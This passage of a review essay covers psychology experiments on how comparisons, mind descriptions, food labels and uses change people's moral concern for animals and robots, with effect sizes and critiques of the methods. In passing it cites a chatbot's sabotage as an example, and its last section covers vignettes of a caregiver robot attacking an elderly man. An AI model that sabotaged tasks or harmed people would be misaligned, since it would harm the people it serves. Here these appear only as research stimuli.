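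Later experiments also raised perceived similarity without changing how people regarded one another. Hodson and Dhont describe two studies of children aged six to ten in which a video about similarities between humans and animals made the children see less of a divide between the two. In the second study, the video had no effect on dehumanization of Black children or on prejudice against them. The reviewers suggest that young children may need a stronger and more concrete intervention.

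In *Humanizing animals does not reduce blatant dehumanization by children or adults*, Zhou, Bowie and colleagues (2024) described animals to adults and children aged five to twelve as having feelings, intentions and beliefs. Both age groups then saw animals as more similar to humans, but neither blatantly dehumanized a human outgroup any less. The researchers suggest that blatant and subtle dehumanization may need different remedies, which would reconcile their result with Costello and Hodson's.

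The experiment by Zhou and colleagues varied what participants heard about animals' minds rather than the direction of a comparison, and its main outcome was how they saw other people. It therefore doesn't contradict the wider moral circles in Study 3, but it does count against the idea that making animals seem more human always improves attitudes to human outgroups.

### Replications and related evidence

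There appears to be no published direct replication of the three comparison studies. A 2024 paper by Jacobs and colleagues could be mistaken for one because its title describes it as a replication of "Bastian et al. (2012)". It successfully replicated a different paper, *Don't Mind Meat?* by Bastian, Loughnan and colleagues (2011), which concerns people's tendency to deny that the animals they eat have minds. The replication therefore provides no evidence about the effect of a comparison's direction.

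The closest support comes from Butterfield (2012), *Mangy mutt or furry friend*, in which 42 participants were more willing to help dogs when a description used human-like language. In a second study, 57 participants rated dogs either on human characteristics, such as being a good listener, or on canine ones, such as being good at listening to commands. Those who rated the human characteristics were more willing to adopt a dog from a shelter and more supportive of animal rights. These results support the idea that humanizing animals increases concern, but neither study tested the effect of comparing humans to dogs.

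### "Robots are like humans" and "humans are like robots"

Most people know far more about humans than about robots, so the contrast model predicts that "robots are like humans" will make the two seem more similar than "humans are like robots" will. This difference in similarity could be larger than it is for animals. Suppose someone can think of three features that robots and humans share, two that only robots have and eleven that only humans have. With the same weights as before, similarity is −0.8 when robots are the subject and −6.2 when humans are. The difference is 5.4, compared with 3.6 in the animal example, even though robots share fewer features with humans than animals do.

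A larger change in perceived similarity need not produce a larger change in moral concern. Bastian and colleagues argue that comparing animals to humans increases concern because it calls attention to sensation. Participants in the 2007 study of mind perception credited a social robot with agency but almost no experience, so comparing robots to humans may mostly call attention to planning and calculation. People could therefore come to see robots as more like humans but hardly care about them more.

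Comparing humans to robots, rather than robots to humans, might mainly affect how people see one another. "Humans are like robots" usually means that people behave mechanically, and Hodson and Dhont discuss a form of dehumanization in which people see others as robots or objects. An experiment that measured only concern for robots would miss such an effect.

Bastian and colleagues did not measure concern for any machine, although their neutral group wrote about telephones and computers. *Extending perspective taking to nonhuman animals and AI* instead asked people to take the perspective of a farmed pig or an artificial entity. Neither exercise had an overall effect on moral attitudes compared with a neutral condition or with instructions to stay objective. The researchers did find indirect effects through empathic concern and a feeling of overlap with the other being. Imagining a robot's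 point of view differs from comparing a robot to a human, so the lack of an overall effect doesn't settle what a comparison would do.

Researchers could adapt Study 3 for robots by asking one group what makes robots similar to humans, another what makes humans similar to robots, and a third something unrelated. Graded ratings would be more sensitive than the circle task. Separate questions about similarity, experience and moral concern would show whether a comparison that makes robots seem more human also makes people care about them.

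## Describing what an animal or a robot can feel

Telling people what kind of mind a being has can change their concern for it more directly than a comparison can. Most experiments that do this vary the information participants receive about the being.

The usual explanation for how descriptions affect moral concern has two steps. In the perception step, a description leads people to attribute more experience or agency to a being. In the concern step, attributing more experience to the being makes them more concerned about it. For example, someone who reads that a pig searches for its dead relatives may attribute richer feelings to the pig and then think that eating it is more wrong.

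To test whether a description changes people's beliefs about an animal or robot, researchers can randomly assign descriptions and ask participants what it can think and feel. Testing whether those beliefs affect moral concern is harder because researchers can't randomly assign beliefs. A description of a pig, for example, might also make it seem more human or more likable, and either could increase concern even if readers' views of its feelings stayed the same. Many studies measure only a description's overall effect on concern, so they can't show whether beliefs about the being's feelings caused it.

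### Traits that make an animal seem wrong to eat

In *When is it wrong to eat animals?*, Leach, Sutton and colleagues (2020) asked 241 British students about 16 fictitious animals with names such as "trablan", so that nobody would have earlier beliefs about them. Some students read that each animal had a particular characteristic, such as planning, tool use, shame or pain. Others read that the animals lacked these characteristics. After each description, the students rated what the animal could think and feel, how wrong it would be to eat it and how guilty they would feel about eating it.

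Students thought it more wrong to eat animals that had the characteristics. Empathy, morality, negative emotions and social bonds made the most difference, while play, spatial reasoning and tool use made the least. Across the 16 characteristics, the more a characteristic raised attributed experience, the more it tended to make eating the animal seem wrong (a correlation of .82). The correlation for attributed agency was −.21 and not statistically significant. In a repetition with 213 students and a different rating scale, the correlations were .62 for experience and −.26 for agency.

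These results fit the two-step explanation, but they don't show that attributing experience caused the moral judgments. In a later study that used 51 more specific characteristics, pain, suffering and sharing food with others were among those that mattered most. People may think an animal that shares food has richer feelings, or they may simply want to protect a kind animal. Moral judgments in that study correlated at .56 with feeling and .22 with thinking, but the difference was not significant. An additional study with only four characteristics found no sign that some mattered more than others.

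Leach and colleagues also tested whether descriptions work for animals that people eat. They expected a weaker effect for pigs, sheep, cows and chickens than for fictitious animals, because people are often motivated to deny that the animals they eat have minds. The 318 students gave the food animals less moral standing (4.73 against 5.48 on a scale from 1 to 7), but the descriptions seemed to affect both kinds of animal equally.

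None of these studies had a neutral condition, so their results can't show whether the descriptions widened moral concern or narrowed it. Narrowing seems likely for animal pain, because most people already assume that animals feel pain. They usually assume that robots don't.

### Early experiments on robots

Nijssen and colleagues (2019) tested descriptions of robots in *Saving the Robot or the Human?*. According to LMU Munich's announcement, *Robot saved, people take the hit*, participants had to decide whether to put one individual at risk to save a group of injured people. The individual was a human, a humanoid robot or a robot that was clearly a machine.

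*What is the value of a robot life?* (2019), an announcement from Radboud University, describes an experiment in which some participants first read a story about a robot. They were less willing to sacrifice the robot for anonymous people if the story gave it thoughts, experiences, pain and emotions. Because that story combined thinking with feeling, a second experiment separated them. Stories about the robot's feelings had a larger effect than stories about its ability to act on its own initiative. Participants were still more willing to sacrifice robots than humans.

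Saving the robot in the dilemma meant leaving people in danger, so the result is stronger evidence of concern for the robot than mild agreement with a statement about robot welfare would be. But the emergency was imaginary, and the measure doesn't separate concern for the robot from any reluctance to take an active part in a sacrifice.

Lima, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights*, gave people information about law rather than minds. They asked 1,270 Americans from Mechanical Turk whether future AI systems or robots should have each of 11 rights. Participants then read illustrated cards, which took about a minute and a half on average, and answered questions about the same rights again. Before reading the cards, participants on average opposed ten of the rights, including the right to life and the right to hold assets, and supported only protection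 from cruel treatment.

Each participant saw one of four sets of cards. The researchers measured the change in support with Hedges' g, which is almost the same as Cohen's d in samples of this size.

| What the cards explained | Change in support (g) |
|---|---|
| Some nonhuman entities, such as a river in New Zealand, already have legal rights | 0.44 |
| Legal personhood is not limited to natural entities | 0.28 |
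| Scholars disagree about what legal personhood requires | 0.14 |
| Women, slaves and children have had fewer rights than other people | 0.13 |

The most effective cards raised average support by 0.41 points on a scale from −2 to 2, but no right moved from average opposition to average support. Support rose most for the rights to sue and to enter contracts, which corporations already have. Lima and colleagues suggest this may be because they had used corporations as an example.

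Participants could therefore become more favorable to robot rights without reading anything about what robots feel. But people can support a legal right without feeling moral concern, just as they can accept that a corporation may sue without thinking that it matters morally for its own sake. Every participant also read one of the four sets of cards, so the study can't show how much support would have changed if people had only answered the questions twice, and the differences between the sets are more informative.

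The study also varied the wording of the questions, which is closer to framing than the cards are. Calling the machines "fully autonomous" slightly raised initial support (g = 0.10). Some rights also drew more support when the statement was about what people could do to the machine, as in "No one should be able to turn off or kill AI programs."

### How a conjoint experiment isolates one feature

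A companion robot may have a face, speak and express emotions, while an industrial robot has none of these features. If people care more about the companion, nobody can tell which feature made the difference. A conjoint experiment, a method used mainly in marketing research, separates the effects of these features by randomly combining many of them.

*Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?* (Ladak, Harris and Anthis, 2024) used this method with 1,163 Americans from Prolific. Each participant saw 13 pairs of artificial beings and chose which being in each pair it would be more morally wrong to harm. A table described both beings on seven of 11 features. For most features, the survey software randomly set the level to "not at all", "somewhat" or "to a great extent".

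Because of this randomization, beings that express emotions are no more likely than others to have a human-like body or a cooperative manner. If participants choose the emotional beings more often, the other features can't explain the difference. The effect of a feature is therefore a simple subtraction:

effect = share of beings chosen with the feature − share chosen without it

Participants were 22.1 percentage points more likely to choose beings that express emotions to a great extent than beings that do not express them at all. Participants chose exactly half of the beings they saw, so the published estimates imply that they chose about 39% of beings with no emotional expression, 49% of those with some and 61% of those with a great deal.

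| Feature | Change in the description | Effect in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Moral judgment | Not at all → to a great extent | 23.7 |
| Emotion expression | Not at all → to a great extent | 22.1 |
| Emotion recognition | Not at all → to a great extent | 18.4 |
| Cooperation with humans | Not at all → to a great extent | 17.6 |
| Body | No physical body → human-like body | 15.9 |
| Damage avoidance | Not at all → to a great extent | 12.2 |
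| Purpose | Entertainment → social companionship | 11.5 |
| Human language | Not at all → to a great extent | 11.3 |
| Autonomy | Not at all → to a great extent | 10.6 |
| Complexity of its program | Not at all → to a great extent | 9.1 |
| Intelligence | Somewhat → to a great extent | 8.4 |

All 11 features had statistically significant effects. The strong effect of emotion expression fits the idea that people feel more concern for things they believe can feel. An earlier experiment by Lee and colleagues also fits this idea. According to Ladak and colleagues, people in that experiment gave robots more moral consideration after reading that the robots could feel, but not after reading that they could think and reflect.

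Other effects fit that idea less well. The 2007 study of mind perception counted morality and emotion recognition as forms of agency, yet both had large effects. Trying to avoid damage, the listed behavior that most resembles a reaction to pain, had only about half the effect of moral judgment. The researchers suggest that people see AI systems as threatening and show more concern for those that seem well-intentioned. The students who were reluctant to eat animals that share food may have reacted similarly. In both cases, people may be rewarding a being for its kindness as well as protecting it from suffering.

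The choices show which being participants favored, but not how much they cared about either. Someone who sees nothing wrong with smashing any machine still had to pick one from each pair, so an effect of 22 percentage points could come partly from people with almost no concern for artificial beings. The design also can't show whether calling a being cooperative widened concern or calling it "not at all" cooperative narrowed it, since the second description may sound hostile and put people off.

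Ladak and colleagues did not ask participants what the beings could feel, so the experiment doesn't test the two steps separately. They described behavior, such as expressing emotions, because some people believe AI systems can never have feelings. A participant could have inferred a feeling from the behavior or responded to the behavior alone.

### Describing autonomy and sentience separately

*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* comes closer to testing the two steps. In its four main experiments, 2,702 Americans read about Corion, a hypothetical artificial assistant. The researchers varied Corion's autonomy (its capacity to govern itself) and sentience (its capacity to sense and feel).

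Each version gave seven facts about Corion and a short example about a cool breeze. The sentient Corion felt intense pleasure at the breeze and stayed content for a long time, while the nonsentient one felt nothing. The autonomous Corion turned itself on when the room cooled and decided to read about wind instead of doing calculations. The nonautonomous one stayed off until someone needed a calculation. All participants then read that Corion's boss had blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime.

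Participants rated Corion's mind and then answered questions about AI systems and robots in general. One set of questions, called moral treatment, covered topics such as whether robots and AI systems deserve respect, and another covered whether they might harm people. Experiment 1 varied only autonomy (254 people), and Experiment 2 varied only sentience (256 people). Experiments 3 and 4 varied both (741 and 1,451 people).

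| Description of Corion | Experiment | Effect on Corion's perceived mind (d) | Effect on moral treatment of AI (d) | Effect on perceived harm from AI (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | 1 | 1.47 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Autonomous | 3 | about 0.8 | about 0.2 | about 0.2 |
| Autonomous | 4 | about 0.7 | about 0.2 | about 0.1 |
| Sentient | 2 | 2.14 | 0.24 (not significant) | 0.32 |
| Sentient | 3 | about 2.5 | about 0.4 | not significant |
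| Sentient | 4 | about 2.0 | about 0.3 | not significant |

The approximate d values for Experiments 3 and 4 are converted from the published F statistics. In Experiment 2, the effect of sentience on moral treatment narrowly missed significance, but sentience did increase participants' agreement that considerations of fairness apply to AI (d = 0.26).

The descriptions had very large effects on how participants saw Corion's mind, which is good evidence that descriptions shape perceptions of mind. Their effects on moral concern were much smaller. This doesn't prove that perceptions of mind have little effect on concern, because participants rated Corion's mind but their concern for robots in general. Believing that one imaginary assistant can feel pleasure gives a person only limited reason to think that all robots deserve respect.

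A pooled analysis of the four experiments gave an average effect of 0.90 for sentience and 0.70 for autonomy. These averages are much larger than the effects on moral concern alone because they also include effects on perceived mind, perceived threat, policy views and the ratings that checked whether participants had understood the descriptions.

Describing Corion as autonomous made AI seem more dangerous in all three experiments that tested it. Describing it as sentient did so only in Experiment 2, where participants also inferred that the sentient Corion was far more autonomous (d = 1.64). When Experiments 3 and 4 specified its autonomy separately, sentience no longer had a significant effect on perceived harm. The perceived threat in Experiment 2 may therefore have come from the inferred autonomy. The researchers also point out that Experiment 3 took place after the release of ChatGPT,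 when people were hearing different news about AI.

In Experiments 3 and 4, autonomy also significantly raised moral treatment scores when the text said that Corion could not feel. Scores were lowest when Corion had neither autonomy nor feelings. Moral concern may therefore depend on more than how much people think Corion can feel. Or participants may not have fully believed that it had no feelings, since they thought it was slightly more sentient when it was autonomous. In Experiment 4, giving Corion both capacities did not produce significantly more moral concern than giving it either one alone.

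These results complicate the findings of the earlier robot studies, in which feelings seemed to matter much more than agency. Autonomy can somewhat increase moral concern for a machine even as it makes the machine more frightening. The newer experiments also measured how participants saw Corion's mind, and they show that a description may greatly change that view but only modestly change moral attitudes. Exploratory mediation analyses suggested that perceived autonomy and sentience helped explain the effects on concern, but such analyses usually can't establish that these perceptions caused the change.

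No group read about Corion without information on the capacities under study. Reinecke, Wilks and Bloom found in *Developmental changes in the perceived moral standing of robots* that adults overwhelmingly denied that a humanoid robot has a mental life or moral standing. If people already assume that machines feel nothing, a text that confirms this should hardly change their concern, so the sentience effect is probably mostly a widening of concern. Whether the autonomy effect is mostly widening or narrowing is harder to guess, because people may expect an AI assistant to do some things on its own.

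### Imagining how a pig or an artificial worker feels

Researchers can also give everyone the same description but ask only some people to imagine the being's feelings. Ladak, Wilks and Anthis (2023) did this in the two perspective-taking experiments mentioned earlier, from *Extending Perspective Taking to Non-Human Animals and Artificial Entities*. This method is closer to framing than to varying the information people receive.

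In the first experiment, 271 Americans read about a farmed pig that was confined in a crowded building and then slaughtered. In the second, 273 read about an emulation, a software copy of a human brain, that worked in unpleasant conditions in a factory until its owners shut it down as obsolete. In each experiment, one group imagined how the being felt, another tried to stay objective and detached, and a neutral group received no instructions.

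| Average moral concern (1 to 7) | Imagined its feelings | Stayed objective | No instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmed pigs | 5.12 | 4.93 | 4.72 |
| Emulations | 3.95 | 4.04 | 4.05 |

Neither experiment found a significant difference between the groups. For imagining the pig's feelings compared with no instructions, the published means and standard deviations give a d of about 0.26, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.03 to 0.55, so a useful effect is still possible. For emulations, d is about −0.05, with an interval from about −0.34 to 0.24, so any widening effect is probably small.

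The instructions may have added little to the articles because everyone read about the physical and psychological effects of the pig's confinement, and people without instructions already reported focusing on its feelings to some extent. Imagining the emulation's feelings may have been difficult because participants found its story much less believable than the pig's (2.51 against 4.32 on a five-point scale).

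The researchers found no overall effect, but they did find indirect effects through empathic concern (feelings such as compassion and sympathy) and self–other overlap (the sense that another being is close to oneself). People who imagined the being's feelings reported more of both than people who stayed objective, and people who reported more of either tended to show more moral concern.

An indirect effect can exist alongside a total effect of zero if something else pushes concern the other way. This is called competitive mediation. Suppose imagining a pig's feelings raises empathy by 1 point compared with staying objective, and each point of empathy raises moral concern by 0.4 points. Suppose staying objective also helps people reason that species doesn't matter morally, which raises their concern by 0.4 points. The two groups then end up equally concerned:

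total effect = effect through empathy + remaining effect = (1 × 0.4) + (−0.4) = 0

In standardized units, imagining an emulation's feelings instead of staying objective had positive effects through empathic concern (+0.07) and self–other overlap (+0.05), but the remaining effect was negative (−0.14). The total effect was −0.03, which differs slightly from the sum of these figures because of rounding. Ladak and colleagues speculate that staying objective may have helped people think more carefully about their values and conclude that a mind's physical basis is morally irrelevant.

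That benefit of objectivity may also be a statistical artifact. As in Laham's mediation analysis, generally warmhearted people may score higher on both measures, which would make empathy's effect on concern look larger than it is. Suppose that in the pig example each point of empathy raises concern by only 0.1 points, but the analysis estimates 0.4. The true effect through empathy would be 0.1, and the remaining effect needed to bring the total to zero would be −0.1 instead of −0.4. The overestimate of 0.3 would therefore create a false effect of the same size in the opposite direction.

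Some of the empathy results depended on the analysis and the comparison group. When the researchers took personal distress into account, empathic concern no longer had a significant indirect effect on speciesism or on substratism, their term for prejudice against a mind because of what it runs on. Compared with the neutral condition, imagining the emulation's feelings had no significant indirect effects, and imagining the pig's had two borderline ones, both through self–other overlap. Part of the apparent benefit of perspective taking may therefore come from asking the comparison group to be detached.

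### Does the experiment assume its own answer?

Anyone who thinks causing pain is wrong, and who learns that a robot feels pain, should conclude that hurting the robot is wrong. An experiment that tells people a robot feels pain and then asks whether hurting it is wrong may therefore show only that they can apply a moral principle they already held to what the researcher told them.

This objection clearly applies to Nijssen's story about a robot with pain and emotions. But the experiment could still have turned out differently, because people might believe that only humans or living things matter, in which case a robot's pain would make no difference to them. The result suggests that at least some people apply their principle about pain to machines, but not that the story changed the principle.

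The Corion experiments are less circular because their moral questions concern AI in general, and a sentient Corion doesn't imply that a robot vacuum cleaner can feel. However, participants may have answered as if they lived in Corion's world, where sentient machines exist. The effect of autonomy is harder to dismiss as circular, since it also appeared when participants were told that Corion had no feelings.

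Participants in the conjoint experiment were never told that the beings felt anything. Many may have treated emotional expression as a sign of feeling, which would again give them a premise about the being's mind. But a machine's cooperativeness or moral judgment doesn't imply that harming it would hurt it, so the effects of those two features can't come only from applying the principle that causing pain is wrong.

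If the effect is circular, with people simply drawing the obvious conclusion from the description, it should appear mainly among those who believe the description and think that a machine's feelings would matter. Some days before the experiment, researchers could ask participants whether they think such feelings would matter. An effect among people who think they wouldn't would need another explanation, such as sympathy or a wish to give the answer the researcher seems to want. That wish is a real concern in the Corion studies, where participants read a list of the assistant's feelings followed by a story about its unfair boss.

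### Hypothetical machines and existing ones

Most of this evidence concerns machines that don't exist. Corion and the factory emulation are fictional, Lima and colleagues asked about future machines, and the beings in the conjoint experiment could exist "now or in the future". A researcher can declare that a fictional machine feels pleasure, but whether an existing chatbot does is a factual question. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* describes experts as agreeing that sentient AI systems do not yet exist, so telling participants that a current product can suffer would present an unsupported claim as fact.

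People don't fully accept claims of sentience even in fiction. Participants who read about the sentient Corion rated its sentience 69 out of 100 on average, although the text left no doubt about it. They would probably be more skeptical of the same claim about a real machine.

Someone who thinks no current machine is sentient might feel great concern for Corion and none for the Roomba. Her answers about Corion would show what she thinks people would owe a machine with feelings, but not how she would treat the machines she owns.

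Descriptions of behavior are easier to apply to existing machines. Some products already express emotions and communicate in human language, so researchers can describe these features truthfully. In one experiment, for example, people received either a high-mind or a low-mind description of NAO, a small humanoid robot, before meeting it.

Even a truthful description can use more or less emotional language. In *Why Care About Robots?*, Coeckelbergh (2018) criticizes moral reasoning that starts from a being's properties, and emphasizes the role of language and appearance, including the language of suffering. One text could say a robot "recoils" when someone hits it, while another says it "reverses". If readers of the first text showed more concern, a researcher would still need to ask what they thought the robot felt, because "recoils" may imply pain.

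## Labels, uses and harmful acts that narrow concern

People who read about an animal's use as food, a robot's deadly job or an AI system's misconduct often credit the being with less feeling or show it less concern, even though they may have learned nothing about its mind. A kangaroo feels no less pain because someone far away eats kangaroos, and one chatbot's sabotage is little evidence of what other chatbots deserve.

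Several processes could explain why labels and uses narrow concern. Calling an animal "food" may draw attention to its taste and away from its pain. People who benefit from using a being may prefer to believe that it feels little, which is called motivated denial of mind. They may also infer from a being's use whether it can suffer, for example by assuming that engineers would not build a mining robot that can. This inference may be reasonable, but the convenience of a belief is not evidence that it is true.

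### Calling an animal food

To test the food label without the motive, Bratanova, Loughnan and Bastian (2011), in *The effect of categorization as food on the perceived moral standing*, chose an animal their participants were unlikely ever to eat. Eighty Americans from Mechanical Turk read about Bennett's tree kangaroo, which lives in Papua New Guinea. Each person read one of four versions:

- Animal: the population is large and steady and breeds quickly.
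- Accidental death: storms often knock the animals out of trees and kill them.
- Collected meat: local people cook the animals that storms have killed.
- Hunted meat: local people hunt and cook the animals.

Participants then rated from 1 to 10 how much the animal would suffer if harmed and how much it deserved moral treatment. The two meat groups thought it would suffer less (d of roughly 0.9, calculated from the published regression). Whether people had hunted the animals or only collected them made no significant difference, and accidental death without any mention of food did not lower the ratings.

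The "animal" version is a neutral condition, so the study shows that the food label lowered perceived suffering. The evidence that it lowered moral concern is weaker. Comparing the two meat groups with the other two gives a d of about 0.38 (p = .097), with a 95% confidence interval from almost no effect to a large one.

Bratanova and colleagues nevertheless report a significant indirect effect on concern through perceived suffering. In standardized units:

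total effect = (−0.403 × 0.511) + 0.019 = −0.187

The label lowered perceived suffering (−0.403), and people who perceived less suffering showed less concern (0.511). The second figure is only correlational, as in the earlier mediation analyses.

Before giving their ratings, participants completed five sentences, including one about what they would like to do to the tree kangaroo. The meat groups mentioned food 1.65 times on average, and the other groups 0.03 times. The researchers take this as a sign that the label had shifted people's attention, but writing about food may also have strengthened the label's effect.

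Because the setting was distant, participants did not have to justify a meal of their own. They may still have had some motive to justify eating meat, since someone who eats beef may like to think that food animals in general feel little.

### Denying minds to animals that people eat

Most people enjoy meat but dislike hurting animals. This conflict can cause cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting against one's own beliefs. Meat-eaters can relieve it by giving up meat or by deciding that the animals they eat have little capacity to think or feel. In *Don't Mind Meat?*, Bastian and colleagues set out to show that people do the latter.

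In Study 1, 63 meat-eating students rated 32 animals. The more mind they attributed to an animal, the less willing they were to eat it (a correlation of −.42) and the more wrong they thought eating it would be (.80). These correlations fit motivated denial, but they would also appear if people avoided eating animals they believed had rich minds.

Study 2 varied the animal's fate. Sixty-six meat-eating students saw pictures of a cow and a sheep standing in grass. They read that one animal would move to other paddocks to graze and that the other would go to an abattoir and become supermarket meat. They rated each animal's capacity for 15 mental states, such as fear and planning, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average rating was 4.30 for the grazing animal and 4.08 for the one bound for slaughter, an effect size (d) of about 0.26.

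The slaughter description always came second, so the ratings might have fallen because the students were repeating the task. Study 3 makes this less likely. Its 120 participants, who had all agreed to eat whatever food the researchers gave them, rated a cow or a sheep and later wrote an essay on how beef or lamb gets from the farm to the supermarket. Half expected to eat that meat afterwards and half expected apples, and the food sat on the table while they wrote. They then rated the animal whose meat they had written about.

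| Average attributed mind (1 to 7) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Expected to eat meat | 4.31 | 4.03 |
| Expected to eat apples | 4.40 | 4.38 |

Both groups had the same facts about the animal and had written the same kind of essay. They differed only in the meal they expected, which gives no information about what a cow can feel. This makes Study 3 much better evidence for motivated denial than a study that changes the animal's description. The apple group had no motive for denial, so comparing the groups also shows narrowing, but in how much mind people attributed to the animal rather than in their moral concern for it.

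Participants who lowered their ratings more also reported slightly less negative emotion (a correlation of −.19), as the dissonance account predicts. The replication by Jacobs and colleagues covered only Studies 1 and 2, not Study 3, which is the paper's best evidence for a motive.

In *The role of meat consumption in the denial of moral status*, Loughnan, Haslam and Bastian (2010) gave people either dried beef or dried nuts to eat. Those who ate the beef then felt less obliged to show concern for animals in general and gave a cow lower moral status.

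### Setting evidence of intelligence aside

Motivated denial should also affect how people use evidence. In *When meat gets personal, animals' minds matter less*, Piazza and Loughnan (2016) asked why many Westerners are outraged by dog meat but comfortable with pork, although both animals are highly intelligent. They found that intelligence strongly affects people's concern for animals in the abstract, but that people disregard it when the judgment bears on their own behavior.

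Faunalytics' *Meat Consumption, Moral Reasoning, And Age* summarizes research finding that adult meat-eaters consider an animal's intelligence when judging how bad it would be to harm it, but only if they don't think of the animal as food. Many are unmoved when they learn that a farmed animal is intelligent, yet they expect other people to care. This suggests that they understand why the information might matter but leave it out of their own judgment.

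Leach and colleagues did not find such selective use of evidence. In their study, describing an animal's mental traits had about the same effect for food animals as for fictitious ones. The descriptions covered traits such as pain and social bonds as well as intelligence, and meat-eaters may find a claim about intelligence easier to dismiss than one about pain.

Comparing people by diet is a poor way to test whether they see less mind in animals to justify eating them. Hankins, Jenkins and colleagues found in *Diet Predicts Mind and Moral Concern* that vegetarians and vegans attribute more mental capacity to most categories of animals than meat-eaters do. But the vegetarians and vegans may have given up meat because they already saw animals this way. The difference also extends beyond food animals, so a wish to justify particular meals is unlikely to explain all of it.

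### Calling the person in a photograph a robot

De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2025), in *Anti-Robot Speciesism*, argue that people treat robots much as they treat food animals. Their six studies concern imaginary robots that look and behave exactly like humans. They propose that people deny such robots human qualities because robots are not biological and because doing so makes it easier to use them.

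In Study 2, two groups of participants saw a photograph of a woman who worked in a pharmacy. One group read that she was human, and the other that she was an advanced humanoid robot. On a scale from 0 to 10 for having consciousness and a soul, the first group gave her an average of 8.60 and the second gave her 1.68. A third group gave Erica, a real humanoid robot, 0.90.

Study 3 described the robot as "completely indistinguishable from humans in every way". Participants still rated it at 1.72 for qualities such as consciousness and empathy, compared with 7.01 for a human with the same face. They also saw the robot as far less of a living organism than the human, and a mediation analysis linked this to the lower ratings.

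These ratings do not necessarily show prejudice. Study 3 described a robot that would match humans in appearance, movement, conversation and work. Someone could believe this and still doubt that the robot was conscious, because behavior may not prove consciousness. Replacing "human" with "robot" also changes a fact about the being, so the change of label gives participants different information.

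The first five studies provide little evidence about moral concern because they mostly measured how comfortable people would be with a robot or how they would rate its service. Someone can avoid a shop staffed by robots and still think it wrong to hurt one. In Study 1, participants expected to feel less at ease with a person in a photograph if they thought the person was a robot (5.67 against 7.01 out of 10).

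In Study 4, participants watched a professor argue either that robots could have conscious minds or that they could not, and then chose which of two organizations would receive a dollar. The American Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Robots received 50% of the choices after the first video and 40% after the second, but the difference was not significant. The researchers also described this organization as promoting the development of human-like robots, so donations to it might have expressed enthusiasm for technology.

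Study 5 measured moral attitudes two days before the main survey by asking 610 participants to rate statements such as "Morally, robots will always count for less than humans". The 65% who scored higher rated a human-like robot's service below a human's, while the others rated the two about equally. Participants who first took the robot for a human and then learned the truth rated its service as low as those who had known from the start.

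### Robots that die in radioactive mines

Study 6 measured moral concern and varied the robots' use. All 519 participants in the analysis read about robots that nobody could tell from humans, "both physically and mentally", and watched a video in which one introduced itself. The control group read nothing more about the robots' lives. A hazardous-work group read that people send the robots into places too dangerous for humans, such as radioactive mines, where radiation damage leads to an early and inevitable death. A death-control group read that the robots' parts wear out naturally until the robots die.

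| Average rating (0 to 100) | Control | Death-control | Hazardous work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to comprehend harm | 47.21 | 48.58 | 40.05 |
| Moral concern | 51.14 | 49.49 | 35.32 |

Concern was 15.8 points lower in the hazardous-work group than in the control group (d = 0.57, 95% confidence interval about 0.35 to 0.79). It was also lower than in the death-control group (d = 0.50), so the mention of death alone can't explain the drop. The control text was neutral because it gave the robots no particular use, so the difference from the control group shows that concern narrowed. This effect is larger than most widening effects in robot studies.

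De Freitas and colleagues attribute the drop to motivated denial. They argue that using human-like robots for deadly work makes people uncomfortable, so people decide that the robots can't comprehend harm and then care less about them. However, in the mediation analysis, lower ratings of that ability account for only 4.17 of the 15.8 points, so even if this figure is right, about three quarters of the drop has some other source.

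The questions may explain part of the rest. Participants rated, for example, how wrong it would be to let the robot die when someone could avoid it. Those who had read about the mines knew that the robots were replacing humans in deadly work, so they might have hesitated to call the practice wrong because the alternative could be to send people, even if they thought the robots could suffer just as much. A question about hurting a robot for no benefit would not involve this trade-off.

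### Convenient belief or reasonable inference

Factors other than motivated denial could also explain the lower ratings of the robots' ability to comprehend harm. A robot meant for radioactive mines may not need to think about its own existence, and its makers would have good reasons not to make it capable of suffering. Readers might also assume that a society would not send robots with rich inner lives to their deaths.

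Anyone who fully accepted the scenario could not reason this way, because the robots were supposed to be mentally indistinguishable from humans. But the control group's average of 47 out of 100 suggests that many participants had doubts, and people who are unsure what a robot can feel might reasonably look to its job for clues. The wording only weakly supports this inference, since participants read that people send the robots to the mines, not that anyone built them for mining.

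The motive is also weaker here than in the meat experiments. Students about to eat roast beef stood to benefit from an animal's death, whereas participants in Study 6 gained nothing from the mines. They might still have wanted to excuse a practice that would benefit society, but the study didn't vary or measure that wish.

Two changes to the experiment would help separate the explanations. The first would follow the beef-and-apples design: everyone would read the same text about mining robots, then half would expect to earn a bonus by sending one of the robots into a mine and half by sending an ordinary drill. The second would vary the robots' original purpose but keep their fate the same.

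| What the researchers vary | Prediction of motivated denial | Prediction of inference from purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Whether participants expect to use the robot themselves | Those who expect to use it attribute less mind to it | No difference |
| Whether engineers built the robot for mining or for care work before its transfer to the mine | Little or no difference | The robot built for mining receives lower ratings |

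Both explanations could be partly right, in which case each change would have some effect. If neither change had an effect, the trade-off with human lives would become a more likely explanation for the drop in concern.

### Robots that hurt people

A robot's behavior might also change how people see its mind. According to moral typecasting theory, people see anyone who does good or evil as an agent, so a robot that attacks someone should seem more capable of planning and acting. Research on dehumanization suggests the opposite, because people often deny full human qualities to wrongdoers.

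In *Robots as Malevolent Moral Agents*, Swiderska and Küster (2020) tested these predictions with stories about an elderly man who trips or falls. In Experiment 1, 125 people read that a caregiver robot either attacked the man or failed to support him. They attributed less agency and consciousness to the robot that attacked than to the one that failed to support him, but about the same capacity for experience. They rated even the attack as not very intentional, at an average of 2.86 on a scale from 1 to 7.

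Experiment 2 had 112 participants and used pictures. The robot raised a club, reached out to help or did nothing.

| Average rating (1 to 7) | Attacks | Helps | Does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity for experience | 2.67 | 3.39 | 2.42 |
| Moral rightness of its behavior | 2.08 | 5.21 | 3.59 |

Swiderska and Küster conclude that people attributed less mind to harmful robots than to benevolent and neutral ones. In Experiment 2, however, participants attributed less mind to the attacking robot only when it was compared with the helpful one, not with the one that did nothing. The result therefore looks more like a widening effect of kindness than a narrowing effect of harm. The robot that did nothing also wasn't entirely neutral, since it stood by while an old man fell, and participants rated this slightly below the midpoint for moral rightness.

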